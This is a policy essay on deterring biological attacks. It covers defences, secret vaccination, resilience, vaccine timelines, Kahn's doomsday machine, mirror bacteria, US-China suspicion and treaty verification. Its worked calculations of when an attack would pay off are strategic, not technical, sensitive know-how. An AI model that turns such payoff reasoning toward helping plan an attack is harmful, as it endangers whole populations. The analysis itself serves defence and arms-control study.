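Most vaccines protect against one pathogen or a few close relatives, but masks, filtered air and sterilisation work against almost anything that spreads through the air or on surfaces. Detection methods also vary in breadth. A test for a known virus finds only that virus, while sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for.

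Only the attacker knows in advance which disease is coming, so it can prepare a narrow defence for its own people and the victim can't. The table uses invented numbers for an attack with a contagious agent. In this example, a secret vaccine prevents four-fifths of the harm to the attacker's own country, and broad defences prevent four-fifths of the remaining harm on each side.

| | No defences | Attacker has a secret vaccine | Attacker has a secret vaccine, both have broad defences |
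|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from harming the rival | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Harm to the attacker's own country | 150 | 30 | 6 |
| Net gain before any retaliation | −50 | 70 | 14 |

Without defences, the attack is not worthwhile even if nobody retaliates. The secret vaccine makes it attractive. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the attacker, the chance of retaliation, p, must then exceed 7 percent to deter the attack. Broad defences on both sides lower this threshold to 1.4 percent. In the earlier example of a nuclear reply to an attack that was hard to attribute, p was 2.25 percent, which would be enough to deter the attack with broad defences on both sides but not in the secret vaccine case.

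Broad defences can still be dangerous. If only the attacker had them, it would have a net gain of 70, the same as with the secret vaccine. They are safer mainly because a rival can see them and has time to copy them. Filtering the air in a country's schools, offices and stations takes years, and nobody could do it secretly.

A government can also advertise broad defences without helping its enemies much. If it publishes a list of its vaccines, an attacker learns which agents to avoid, but knowing that public buildings have clean air gives the attacker no obvious advantage.

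Some new vaccines fall between the two types. Euronews' *Scientists design first 'universal vaccine' with the help of AI* (2026) described one that could protect people against viruses not yet identified. Such vaccines usually target a family of related viruses, so an attacker might still find an agent outside that family.

### Could a state secretly vaccinate its own people?

Jha, Pottinger and McKnight (2024) suggest in *The U.S. could soon face a threat 'more powerful' than nuclear weapons* that a dictatorship might "covertly vaccinate" its people before an attack. Two are former White House officials, and the third works for a company that sells disease monitoring to the American government. They mention the idea only briefly and don't discuss whether it would work.

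Secretly vaccinating a whole country would be difficult. Even the American smallpox campaign before the Iraq war, which was public, reached fewer than one in ten of the civilians it was meant to cover. A dictatorship could make vaccination compulsory and tell people that they were getting a routine injection. The Soviet government vaccinated 50,000 people after the 1971 smallpox outbreak and kept the episode quiet for decades. But vaccinating hundreds of millions would take large factories and a huge workforce. If 100,000 people knew the real purpose and each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be about 86 percent. If only 500 knew, it would be about 1 percent, so secrecy would depend heavily on how well the government could deceive its own health workers.

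Vaccination would also leave antibodies in people's blood that could serve as evidence. Foreign scientists would be unlikely to notice them before the outbreak, because they wouldn't know which antibodies to look for. Once it began they would know, and they could test the country's emigrants and travellers. Even without those tests, a large country that barely suffered in a pandemic would be the obvious suspect. Vaccination would therefore protect the attacker from the disease but make retaliation more likely.

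The government would also have little idea whether its vaccine worked. Researchers normally find out by vaccinating some people who are likely to catch the disease and comparing how many fall ill with how many do in an unvaccinated group. Nobody can do this secretly with a disease that isn't circulating. The government would have to risk its population's lives on evidence from animal experiments and antibody levels.

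Even a good vaccine might not keep working. COVID-19 vaccines became much less effective at preventing infection as new variants appeared, though they still protected fairly well against severe illness. A contagious weapon would spread through billions of unvaccinated people and could return to the attacker's country in a different form. Damage to the world economy would also hurt the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

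Vaccinating only soldiers and officials is more plausible. Armies routinely vaccinate their troops, and the American military's smallpox campaign went far better than the civilian one. Vaccinating these groups could be enough if the attacker used an agent that doesn't spread from person to person. A contagious agent would put the attacker's own civilians at risk, which only an unusually callous or desperate government would accept.

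### Deterrence by resilience

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider biology "offense-dominant" because pathogens copy themselves while defences are scattered, expensive and slow to react. They doubt that anyone could stop a determined state from releasing a disease, and in their scenario of such an attack, nobody recognises it for months. They propose limiting the damage and speeding up recovery until an attack no longer seems worthwhile.

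This works by lowering B, so in practice it is a broad form of denial, although they present it as an alternative to both punishment and denial.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' plan starts with prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they expect some attacks to get through, so the next step is earlier detection. BioWatch has about 600 air collectors and takes 12 to 36 hours to produce a result, but it detects only known agents released into the air, and it played no part in detecting COVID-19. Sewage monitoring did better, picking up the virus four to seven days before the number of patients surged. The American sewage network covers 42 to 47 percent of the population and also tests mainly for known pathogens. Under the plan, every site would be able to sequence all the genetic material in its samples within five years. Sites covering 80 percent of the population would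 also sequence priority samples by the next day.

Another proposal is a reserve of industrial capacity. Companies would commit around 10 percent of their laboratories, computing power and factories for emergency use, in return for guaranteed government contracts. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines have promised aircraft to the American military since 1951. The government has activated it three times. Other proposals include permanent clinical trial networks in major hospitals, domestic and allied production of reusable protective equipment, and a trust fund to keep disease monitoring funded between emergencies.

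South Korea's response to COVID-19 supports the emphasis on preparation. South Korea and the United States both detected their first case on January 20, 2020. By mid-February South Korea was running about 20,000 tests a day, while American rules prevented many laboratories from using tests they could make. The two countries had the same technology, but South Korea had arranged in advance to authorise tests quickly.

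Mauroni doubts that defences could ever convince an enemy that an attack would fail. He points out that in 2021 the United States had approved vaccines against only two of the top ten biological warfare agents. In his view, programmes like the one that produced COVID-19 vaccines reduce casualties but do not deter attacks.

Mauroni asks too much of defences, because they can help to deter an attack that they would only partly stop. Suppose an attacker stands to gain 10, would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at 0.6 percent. Its expected loss is 6, so it attacks. If better defences halved the gain to 5, it would not attack. Mauroni is right that this works only if the attacker notices the defences and believes in them. Defences also do little to deter someone who would be satisfied with a few thousand deaths and a panic, or to deter an attack on crops.

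### Kaelber's middle path

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Rutgers University virologist Jason Kaelber (2026) argues that the "cornerstone" of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, along with a few measures specific to AI. He reasons that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent entirely new ones or replace the supplies needed to make them. He criticises both people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and biologists who think it adds nothing to what experts can do. He also doubts that slowing the development of leading models or strengthening their safeguards would prevent biological threats as well as it would cyberattacks.

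This advice is useful even without an attack, because there will be natural pandemics. But it depends on AI-designed viruses staying close to natural ones, and the AI-designed bacteriophages suggest that future designs could differ more. Limited supplies are also a weaker obstacle for a great power than for the small teams Kaelber has in mind.

He is more optimistic than most about the race between attack and defence, and expects AI to deliver "cures before harms". One reason is that AI has made it much easier to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an important step in developing many drugs. By his figures, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. The same progress makes hostile research cheaper, but far more people are working on medicines than on weapons.

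### The speed and cost of each side

By Koblentz's 2003 figures, a new vaccine cost about $350 million, more than Iraq's entire biological weapons programme, and took eight to ten years to develop. At that price, vaccines for the roughly 20 agents on the American priority list for bioterrorism would have cost $7 billion, about a third of what Mauroni says the United States spends each year on public health work against infectious diseases. For a rich country, the bigger problems were that the vaccines would have taken a decade to develop and that an attacker could have chosen an agent they didn't cover.

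Vaccine development is now much faster. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genome, and regulators authorised them within a year. Manufacturing enough for the whole American population took roughly another year, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

The best recent test is the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response by CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics. CEPI awarded its first contracts within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials, and volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first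 reported case. Getting from first case to first doses took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, even though work on a vaccine had already begun.

The vaccine effort was still too slow to contain the outbreak. In August, CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that a trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease began on October 26, but at first it tested only an existing vaccine for the related Ebola virus. The first vaccine made for Bundibugyo joined the trial on November 30, more than six months after the declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The manufacturer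 had made about 620,000 doses without knowing whether they worked. The United States would need more than 500 times as many to give everyone one dose.

A great power would have better hospitals and far more money than Congo, but an airborne disease could spread much faster than Bundibugyo. CEPI's long-term goal, the 100 Days Mission, is to have vaccines ready within about 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. In that time, an outbreak that doubled every week would grow from 100 cases to about 2 million. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, it would grow to about 14,000. Broad defences are therefore most valuable in the first months, when no vaccine exists.

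Detection is cheap by comparison. The American government spent about $500 million on its sewage-monitoring network between 2021 and 2024, or roughly $3 for each person covered. If an outbreak is doubling every week, finding it four to seven days earlier leaves a third to a half fewer people infected when the response begins. Sequencing everything in each sample would cost considerably more than the current tests, but it would save $138 billion if it reduced the cost of one pandemic like COVID-19 by 1 percent.

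Attackers have also become faster. Coller (2026), in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*, says that people can now design biological weapons faster than they can develop traditional defences, and recommends mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new disease. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, estimate that synthesising a pathogen costs under $100,000. They expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, because software improves much faster than anyone can build physical defences. Their figure leaves out most of what a military weapon requires, including delivery and a trained organisation. Even so, a defender has to make, test and distribute protection for a whole population against an attacker who needs only one working agent.

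### When offence might lead

In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, Shulman (2020) expects sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robots to eventually become so cheap that a rich society could contain any new pandemic or biological attack immediately. Everyone could be tested often for every pathogen, and ordinary buildings could use the methods that protect workers in the highest-security laboratories from the deadliest agents. These defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen and are of little use for making weapons. If he is right, the danger would be a "time of perils" that ends once they are in place.

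If Shulman is right, contagious weapons would eventually be of little use for attack or deterrence. His case is stronger on the technology than on whether people would pay for the defences and put up with them, since many refused to wear even simple masks during COVID-19.

The dangerous period would begin when AI made new weapons reliable enough for a state to want them, and would end only when broad defences were widespread. No public evidence shows that it has begun, but a secret programme could reach that point without anyone else knowing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' five-year targets would improve detection in the United States by about 2031 if work started now, and clean air in most buildings would probably take longer. But the administration's 2026 budget request proposed a cut of roughly a third to the main American agency that funds emergency vaccines and treatments. Shulman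 hopes that AI will help to install the defences before serious threats emerge, but AI can't do much to speed up the replacement of ventilation in millions of buildings.

A state's biological weapon would lose value as its rivals' defences improved, which could tempt the state to use it early. The threat of nuclear retaliation should usually deter a great power from doing so, but the pressure would be greater on a weaker state that had no other deterrent. Spreading the defences to many countries at about the same time would at least keep any one of them from becoming safe enough to attack the others, but during COVID-19 rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

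## Whether a weapon that would also destroy its user can deter

If a government can't confine a disease to the enemy or secretly vaccinate its own people against it, releasing the disease would be self-destructive even if nobody retaliated. Blowback makes B negative in the inequality pC > B, as it did for the attacker without a vaccine in the earlier table, so the attacker holds back even if p is zero.

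When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, one reason he gave was blowback, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", according to *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. But the risk of blowback restrains only a government that expects it. Japan evidently did not expect it in 1941, when its own troops caught cholera from one of its attacks on China.

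The same blowback makes a threat to use the weapon hard to believe. Suppose a country values everything it has at 1,000 and loses 300 of that in an invasion. Releasing an uncontrollable disease would not recover the 300, and it would put the remaining 700 at risk. Nuclear retaliation may also achieve nothing once deterrence has failed, but it is aimed at the enemy's population rather than the retaliator's own survivors. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from the American nuclear strategist, includes Kahn's remark that "the nation does not destroy itself in cold blood".

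### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, examined the most extreme case in his book *On Thermonuclear War* and in an article, *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960). He imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Kahn was not recommending this. According to Air Force Magazine's introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an excerpt from the book that the magazine reprinted in 2014, he wanted to show what was wrong with the common view that any nuclear war would be all-out and automatic.

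Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the doomsday machine would probably do better than any rival system on the first five.

An uncontrollable pathogen would also be frightening, though perhaps less so to the people who decide whether to go to war. Kahn stressed that his doomsday machine would kill the Soviet leader along with the Soviet population, whereas leaders with filtered air and stored food might hope to outlast an epidemic.

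Kahn used "inexorable" to mean that the enemy could neither destroy the device beforehand nor weaken its owner's resolve. A pathogen meets only the first of these conditions. Small stocks are easy to hide, so a first strike would probably miss some of them. But unless the state automated the release, somebody would have to carry it out knowing that it endangered their own family.

A doomsday pathogen would be much less persuasive than Kahn's machine. Kahn thought even the most simple-minded person would understand what his machine could do. The owner of a pathogen could not demonstrate it without causing the disaster, so rivals could hope that the outbreak would fade out or that their defences would hold. The owner would also have to tell them about the weapon, which would mean admitting a violation of the BWC. Daniel Ellsberg, who drafted nuclear war plans for McNamara, recalls that the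 Soviet leader in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* installs a doomsday machine before revealing it, and a single American bomber then sets it off.

A pathogen might easily be cheaper than Kahn's doomsday machine. His $10 billion estimate would be more than $100 billion in today's money, and AI might bring the cost of a biological equivalent far below that. However, Kahn also counted on the expense as a safeguard, because a project that large would face budget reviews it could never survive. In two years of briefings, he found that senior officers and officials rejected the idea, while some scientists and engineers were attracted to it. He found their interest disquieting but thought they were unlikely to get such an expensive project started. A cheap project would be easier to start, and enthusiastic scientists helped start several of the biological programmes that Cross and Carus describe.

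Accidents are a worse problem for a pathogen than for Kahn's doomsday machine. Kahn thought his device would be less likely to go off by mistake than complicated missile forces, because it was simple and had very few buttons, although he still considered the risk unacceptable. A pathogen can escape by accident through one infected laboratory worker, which could start the same pandemic as a release ordered by the head of government.

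The machine was not controllable enough. Kahn wrote that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He didn't think a reliable switch for leaders would solve this, because neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. A pathogen is even harder to control. Its owner could at most control its release, and could not afterwards offer to stop the epidemic in return for a ceasefire.

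Kahn's objection applies even if such a weapon makes war less likely. He thought the United States and NATO could reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed, but would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion. Suppose a nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 200 million people, for an average of 2 million deaths a year. If a doomsday pathogen cut the chance of war to 0.2 percent but raised the toll to 2 billion, the average would double to 4 million. The pathogen would have to make war ten times less likely to keep the average at 2 million, even without counting deaths from accidents.

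Most of those people would live in countries with no part in the dispute. John Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's warning against looking too dangerous to neutrals, who "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". A state that threatened all of them could expect very few allies. Kahn also thought many people would regard building a doomsday machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, so the owner might cause the war it wanted to prevent.

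### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), is "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that can't convincingly threaten to start a catastrophe may still be able to create a risk of one. During a Cold War crisis, for example, both sides put their forces on alert, which made a false alarm or a panicked decision more likely. Soviet leaders could be certain that no American president would choose all-out war and still fear that their own aggression might lead to it.

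This helps an owner whose threat to release a pathogen deliberately would sound absurd. It also fits Kahn's view, which is close to Martin's argument, that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than certain but lesser damage.

Schelling explains that the risk of mutual destruction has to come in degrees. He imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. The threat can work because each increase in speed adds some danger. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach that speed, and the hitchhiker would know it.

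A pathogen in secure storage poses little risk of unintended release. To use that risk to deter a rival, a government would have to make a release more likely as the crisis got worse, for instance by moving stocks out of storage or giving more officers authority over them. The rival would have to notice that the risk had risen. Schelling points out that nobody can raise the risk simply by announcing that it was 2 percent yesterday and is 7 percent today.

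The government would also have to reduce the risk again once the rival backed down. Bombers on alert can return to base, and both sides then know the crisis is over. With a contagious agent, someone could become infected during the alert and fall ill a week after it ended.

Schelling's formula for threats that may go off by mistake can be adapted to show how demanding this is. Let p now be the chance of a release if the rival attacks, and q the chance of a release even if it holds back. Suppose each side has 10 at stake in the dispute and would lose 1,000 in a pandemic. The threat is worth making only if

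q < 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

and it deters the rival only if p is about one percentage point higher than q. The gap matters because the rival faces the risk q whatever it does. Poor laboratory safety raises p and q together, so it makes the world more dangerous without giving anyone a reason to behave better.

The element of chance could also come from the leader. Pauly and McDermott's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* emphasises that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control, and that neither side can be sure what the other's leader is feeling. An enraged leader might order a release that a calm one would not. This is probably the most plausible way to get a high p with a low q, but it is hard to base a national strategy on the possibility that the president will act in anger. Kahn expected that a president who calmed down long enough to consider the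 situation would see little sense in revenge, and organising a release would probably give him time to calm down.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the closest thing to a biological doomsday machine that scientists have seriously discussed. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but known life consistently uses one form of each major type. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and according to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, evolution could not produce one from existing life.

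In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, citing risks to people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or kill bacteria whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check would probably fail for the same reason. In Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*, one of the signatories compares the possible infections to those of people born with a defect in one part of the immune system, who often die in childhood. Mirror bacteria would probably evade several parts at once.

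The scientists also doubted anyone could undo a release. In their technical report, quoted by Micah Hanks of The Debrief, they wrote that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

Some of the signatories had once hoped to create mirror life. Two scientists who had spent much of their careers trying to build synthetic cells wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the research should stop unless compelling evidence showed the risk to be acceptable. Their warning is more convincing because they were arguing against their own field. The size of the danger is still uncertain. A scientist involved in the warning told the University of Utah that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, and a US National Academies workshop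 identified a need for research to narrow the differences between experts.

Most estimates, including the one in *Mirror Life* (UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026), put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) gave a range of 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) put the upper end at 50. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) still described the organisms as hypothetical. According to Ireland, no group is known to be trying to make them, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

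These estimates could prove too long. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might bring the date forward. Scientific American compares the task to the Human Genome Project, which cost billions. A great power could afford either amount, and so could many smaller states.

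Cuéllar and colleagues think states can avoid repeating the history of nuclear weapons, partly because nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit. The clearest civilian use would be making certain mirror molecules for medicines, but chemists can already make them without living mirror cells. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative also sees "no practical benefit" in mirror life.

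Cuéllar and colleagues write mostly about civilian benefits and don't address a government that wants mirror bacteria because they are dangerous. Kahn's tests cover much of what they leave out. A nuclear power can destroy a base or a city, stop, and still have a country to govern. A government with mirror bacteria could not use them on any scale without endangering its own people, crops and livestock, and it could not prove beforehand that they would work. Cuéllar and colleagues' conclusion is therefore convincing for a great power that has nuclear weapons and a lot to lose.

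### Would a desperate regime think differently?

Kahn thought that, apart from morality, politics and repugnance, the superpowers would not build a doomsday machine mainly because both were fairly satisfied with their position. He worried more about a state like the Germany of 1933, with advanced technology and leaders "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". He thought such a state was more likely to use the machine to protect itself from a full-scale attack while it bullied its neighbours than simply to demand obedience on pain of annihilation. Ireland reports similar fears about a rogue state making mirror life, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that falling costs could widen the range of actors who might try.

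For a regime facing destruction, the threat could even be rational. In the earlier calculation, a government with only 10 at stake could tolerate about a 1 percent chance of an accidental release. Now suppose a dictator would certainly lose power, and probably his life, without the threat. He counts that as a loss of 900 and a pandemic as a loss of 1,000. Successful deterrence saves him 900, while a release leaves him only 100 worse off than defeat would. He should accept any chance of release, q, below 900 / (900 + 100), or 90 percent. Rivals who understood this might take him seriously. Iraq's advance orders to its missile commanders in 1991 show that a government expecting the worst may delegate the decision to launch.

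Slate describes accounts by American analysts that the Soviet Union, which Kahn considered a satisfied power, activated a variation of a doomsday machine in the mid-1980s. If those accounts are right, Kahn was too confident about the superpowers. But a government can automate its existing nuclear missiles without building something meant to kill everyone, including its own people.

A desperate regime would also have strong reasons to choose something else. Mirror bacteria would take years to develop, and Kahn expected a crisis to be over before a frightened government could get a doomsday project under way, so the regime would have to start long before it was desperate. AI might shorten the work, but probably not to the few weeks or months that a crisis usually lasts.

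The dictator would also depend on people who do not share his reasons for releasing the weapon. An officer who could surrender and go home might count defeat as a loss of 50 and a pandemic as a loss of 1,000, so he would have a strong reason to disobey, and the dictator's enemies would encourage him to. Automating the release would remove the need for the officer, but a faulty sensor could then start the pandemic.

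Blackmail would be difficult too. Kahn imagined a state that cooled the earth by five degrees a year through a process that only it could reverse. The state could prove its resolve by starting the process, then stop once other countries gave in. Nobody could do this with mirror bacteria, because the blackmailer couldn't stop them from spreading after releasing them.

A nuclear weapon or a non-contagious biological one would serve the same regime better, because the regime could use either without killing its own population. Kahn thought China was the country most likely to be a reckless power within the next decade or two. China acquired nuclear weapons and pledged not to use them first. John Wohlstetter acknowledges that it "turned out better" than Kahn feared, but thinks Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fit Kahn's description.

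A desperate regime would therefore probably want mirror bacteria only if it could not get a less suicidal deterrent and had time to prepare. Such regimes should be rare, but one might be enough to cause a release. If its laboratory had a 0.5 percent chance of an accidental release each year, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about 10 percent.

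## How rivals read each other, and whether they could agree on limits

Desperate regimes are rare, but governments often suspect a rival of having a weapons program that doesn't exist. Nathan Paxton warned in a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that what the United States and China believe about each other may drive the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons more than what AI can do. The post appeared on September 24, 2026, the day President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House.

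### How suspicion could spread from AI to biology

Paxton relies on Robert Jervis's work on how leaders interpret ambiguous signals. Jervis argued that leaders act on their perceptions more than on facts and generally assume the worst about a rival, and that suspicion in one area spills over into others. Paxton applies this to the competition over AI. Prominent Americans, from Senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want their country to keep its lead and deny China the benefits. Leading figures in the United States also say that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity.

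A Chinese official who heard both claims might conclude that the United States wanted sole control of something it believed could kill everyone. He might then wonder what else it was willing to do, and think it more likely that it wanted a biological weapon. This security dilemma could arise even if American biologists had done nothing new.

A calculation shows how the spillover would work. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 5 percent chance that the United States has a secret offensive programme. They then learn of a new high-security American laboratory, which they think is three times as likely to exist if there is such a programme as if there isn't. Their estimate rises to about 14 percent. If the AI race had already raised their starting estimate to 20 percent, the same laboratory would raise it to about 43 percent.

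Judging intent is difficult even with detailed records. Paxton notes that Anthropic considered the user's country and any attempt to hide an identity or location, as well as the science, when it assessed its misuse cases. This makes sense for a company, but a government that reasons the same way will find an experiment more sinister when a rival's scientists do it. Concealment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services have to hide their location to use its models.

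Cross and Carus's history gives some reason to doubt that such fears would lead states to build new weapons. Governments have suspected one another for decades, yet the number of known programmes has not risen. A nuclear power that fears a biological attack also has better options than building biological weapons of its own. It can stockpile medicines, threaten nuclear retaliation or expose the rival publicly.

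This pattern is only partly reassuring. Mistaken fear of Germany encouraged the Allied programmes, and Soviet scientists disbelieved the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 even though their country had plenty of nuclear weapons. The count of known programmes may also be too low, because some may never have been discovered. Still, between two states with secure nuclear forces, suspicion seems more likely to cause a misjudgement in a crisis than to start a biological arms race. Paxton's worry about new programmes is more convincing if China comes to believe that American AI will soon make Chinese nuclear forces vulnerable.

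### Findings and accusations

The US State Department publishes the most systematic public judgements on other countries' biological work. In its compliance report of April 2025, it judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but said only that Chinese and Iranian activities raised concerns (State Department, 2025).

The department said that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and was using AI in that work (The Washington Times, 2025). In an earlier edition of its report, the department said that China had carried out offensive work until 1987, three years after it joined the treaty, and had never fully disclosed it. Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet American officials about the matter, according to The Washington Times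 (2022).

These are the US government's conclusions about its rivals, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. The United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so its word alone is not proof. The finding about Russia is the best supported, because the Soviet programme was real and no foreign government ever confirmed that it had closed. The concern about China is much vaguer, because research "with potential military applications" could describe much ordinary biotechnology, including American biodefence. The use of AI in that research gives little further reason for concern, since scientists everywhere now use it.

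Russia accuses the United States of running a worldwide network of biological weapons laboratories. *US' Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (June 2026), an article by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, called the laboratories in Ukraine "just the tip of the iceberg". One of its sources was a co-founder of a group called the Bioweapon Truth Commission. In 2022 Russia took its allegations about Ukraine to the UN Security Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets a member complain of a violation. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes this as the only use of Article VI so far and calls the theory behind it debunked. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

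The Russian story builds on documented American spending. The Pentagon said in 2022 that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, to secure dangerous pathogens and improve disease monitoring. The spending shows that the American military was involved, but not that anyone was making weapons, and the Russian government has not produced evidence that they were.

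China's public position has leaned toward Russia's. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, then a foreign ministry spokesman, demanded that the United States explain its activities at what he said were 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. He also accused it of being the only country to block a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The claim about the laboratories has the same weakness as Russia's, but the complaint about verification has a real basis, because the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001.

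The American case against Russia is therefore much stronger than the Russian case against the United States, but that may not help much in a crisis. Russian officers who have heard their government's accusation for years may believe it, and a foreign public used to false claims may dismiss a true one as propaganda.

### The dead zone

An agreement with inspections could in principle settle such disputes, but some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

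If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must examine a site closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, a close examination will expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to any violation, which is more than governments will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

Biotechnology, with its dual-use equipment, and AI both fit this description well. The same AI model can help design a medicine or a weapon, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to judge its purpose might learn how to copy it.

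Missiles are easier to limit. A long-range missile has almost no civilian use, and the two sides could use satellites to count the silos limited by the first American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s. The last US-Russian treaty of this kind, New START (2010), allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that in 2020 the US government found both countries in full compliance, even while it accused Russia of violating other treaties.

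Nuclear inspectors also had more room for error. If Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads, it would have exceeded its limit by about 3 percent, which would hardly have changed the balance. The Biological Weapons Convention allows no weapons, so a single hidden programme could matter a great deal.

Finding that programme by random inspection would take a long time. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that could hide a weapons programme, only one does, and inspectors visit 50 a year. They have a 2.5 percent chance of visiting the right site in any year and about a 22 percent chance over ten years, and they might not recognise it when they get there. Intelligence that narrowed the list to 100 sites would raise the yearly chance to 50 percent, so inspections depend heavily on knowing where to look.

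Limits on countable weapons are easier to verify, which makes an agreement possible, but governments must still want one. New START expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump declined President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its main limits for another year, and said he wanted talks that included China.

### The failure of 2001 and the talks since

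The members of the Biological Weapons Convention came closest to a verification system in 2001. A negotiating group had worked since 1995 on a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve confidence in compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year without a result.

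The United States objected that inspections would be both too weak and too intrusive, which is almost exactly the dead zone. But it also had a stake in that conclusion. About six weeks after it rejected the draft, reporters revealed some of its secret biodefence projects. Those projects help to explain why American officials disliked the idea of visits and why other countries might have wanted them.

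The objection also overlooked that imperfect inspections can reassure a suspicious rival. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has a programme, and inspectors would find a real one half the time. If they find nothing, the estimate falls to about 11 percent. That is weak evidence of innocence, but Paxton's argument suggests that nearly halving a false suspicion could be valuable. Inspections reassure only if the suspicious government believes that the inspectors saw the sites that mattered.

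The current talks are less ambitious. A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of seven subjects, and must report to a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing* (2026), delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained far apart on controls on transfers of materials and technology. They had only five negotiating days left. Treaty members decide by consensus, so one government can block the result, as the United States did in 2001.

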